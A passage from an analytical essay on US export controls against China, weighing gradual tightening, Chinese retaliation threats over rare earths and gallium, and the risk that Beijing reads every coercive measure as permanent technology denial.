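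But small steps also give the target time to stockpile, and it learns from each partial control what to buy before the next one. A government that tightens slowly enough to avoid retaliation may deny the target very little.

Beijing also partly sets the threshold. If Washington holds back whenever China threatens to retaliate, Beijing can threaten more often and over smaller measures. China would then have used threats to gain an effective veto over US export controls, which it could not get by negotiation.

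Kilcrease's advice therefore works best if the United States also reduces China's ability to retaliate. With other sources of rare earths and gallium, it could tighten controls further before retaliation became too harmful to accept. New mines and refineries take years to build, so for now the advice mainly supports concentrating on the controls that matter most. A limit on chipmaking equipment may be worth a confrontation. The affiliates rule closed a gap, but Washington could have closed part of it by listing the most important subsidiaries individually.

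### When the target sees denial everywhere

All these predictions assume that the target knows which goal the sender is pursuing. The most serious objection is that China may no longer see a difference between coercion and denial. If it thinks the United States wants to hold it back, it will read a coercive measure as more denial and see no point in meeting the demand.

Suppose China thinks there is a 75% chance that an American demand is a pretext and that the controls will stay in place whether or not China complies. Under the compliance condition, the largest concession it would make then falls by three-quarters, for example from 80 to 20, even if Washington is sincere.

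Each side's misreading can then reinforce the other's. Washington sees China refuse a reasonable demand, concludes that it has not applied enough pressure, and adds more controls. Beijing takes the new controls as confirmation that Washington's real goal was always to deny China the technology.

Some evidence supports the objection. In its statement of 17 November, the foreign ministry called a rule that offered no terms "economic coercion" and also accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries. The brief curbs on chip-design software were plainly a bargaining measure, but Beijing responded by funding domestic suppliers, as it would have done if it had expected the curbs to be permanent.

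However, Beijing also bargained over those curbs and later over the affiliates rule, while treating the November rule as a separate matter. So it seems to distinguish between American controls, even if its spokespeople use one word for all of them. But it no longer relies on that distinction. It negotiates for relief while paying for substitutes, which is sensible when it cannot tell how long any relief will last.
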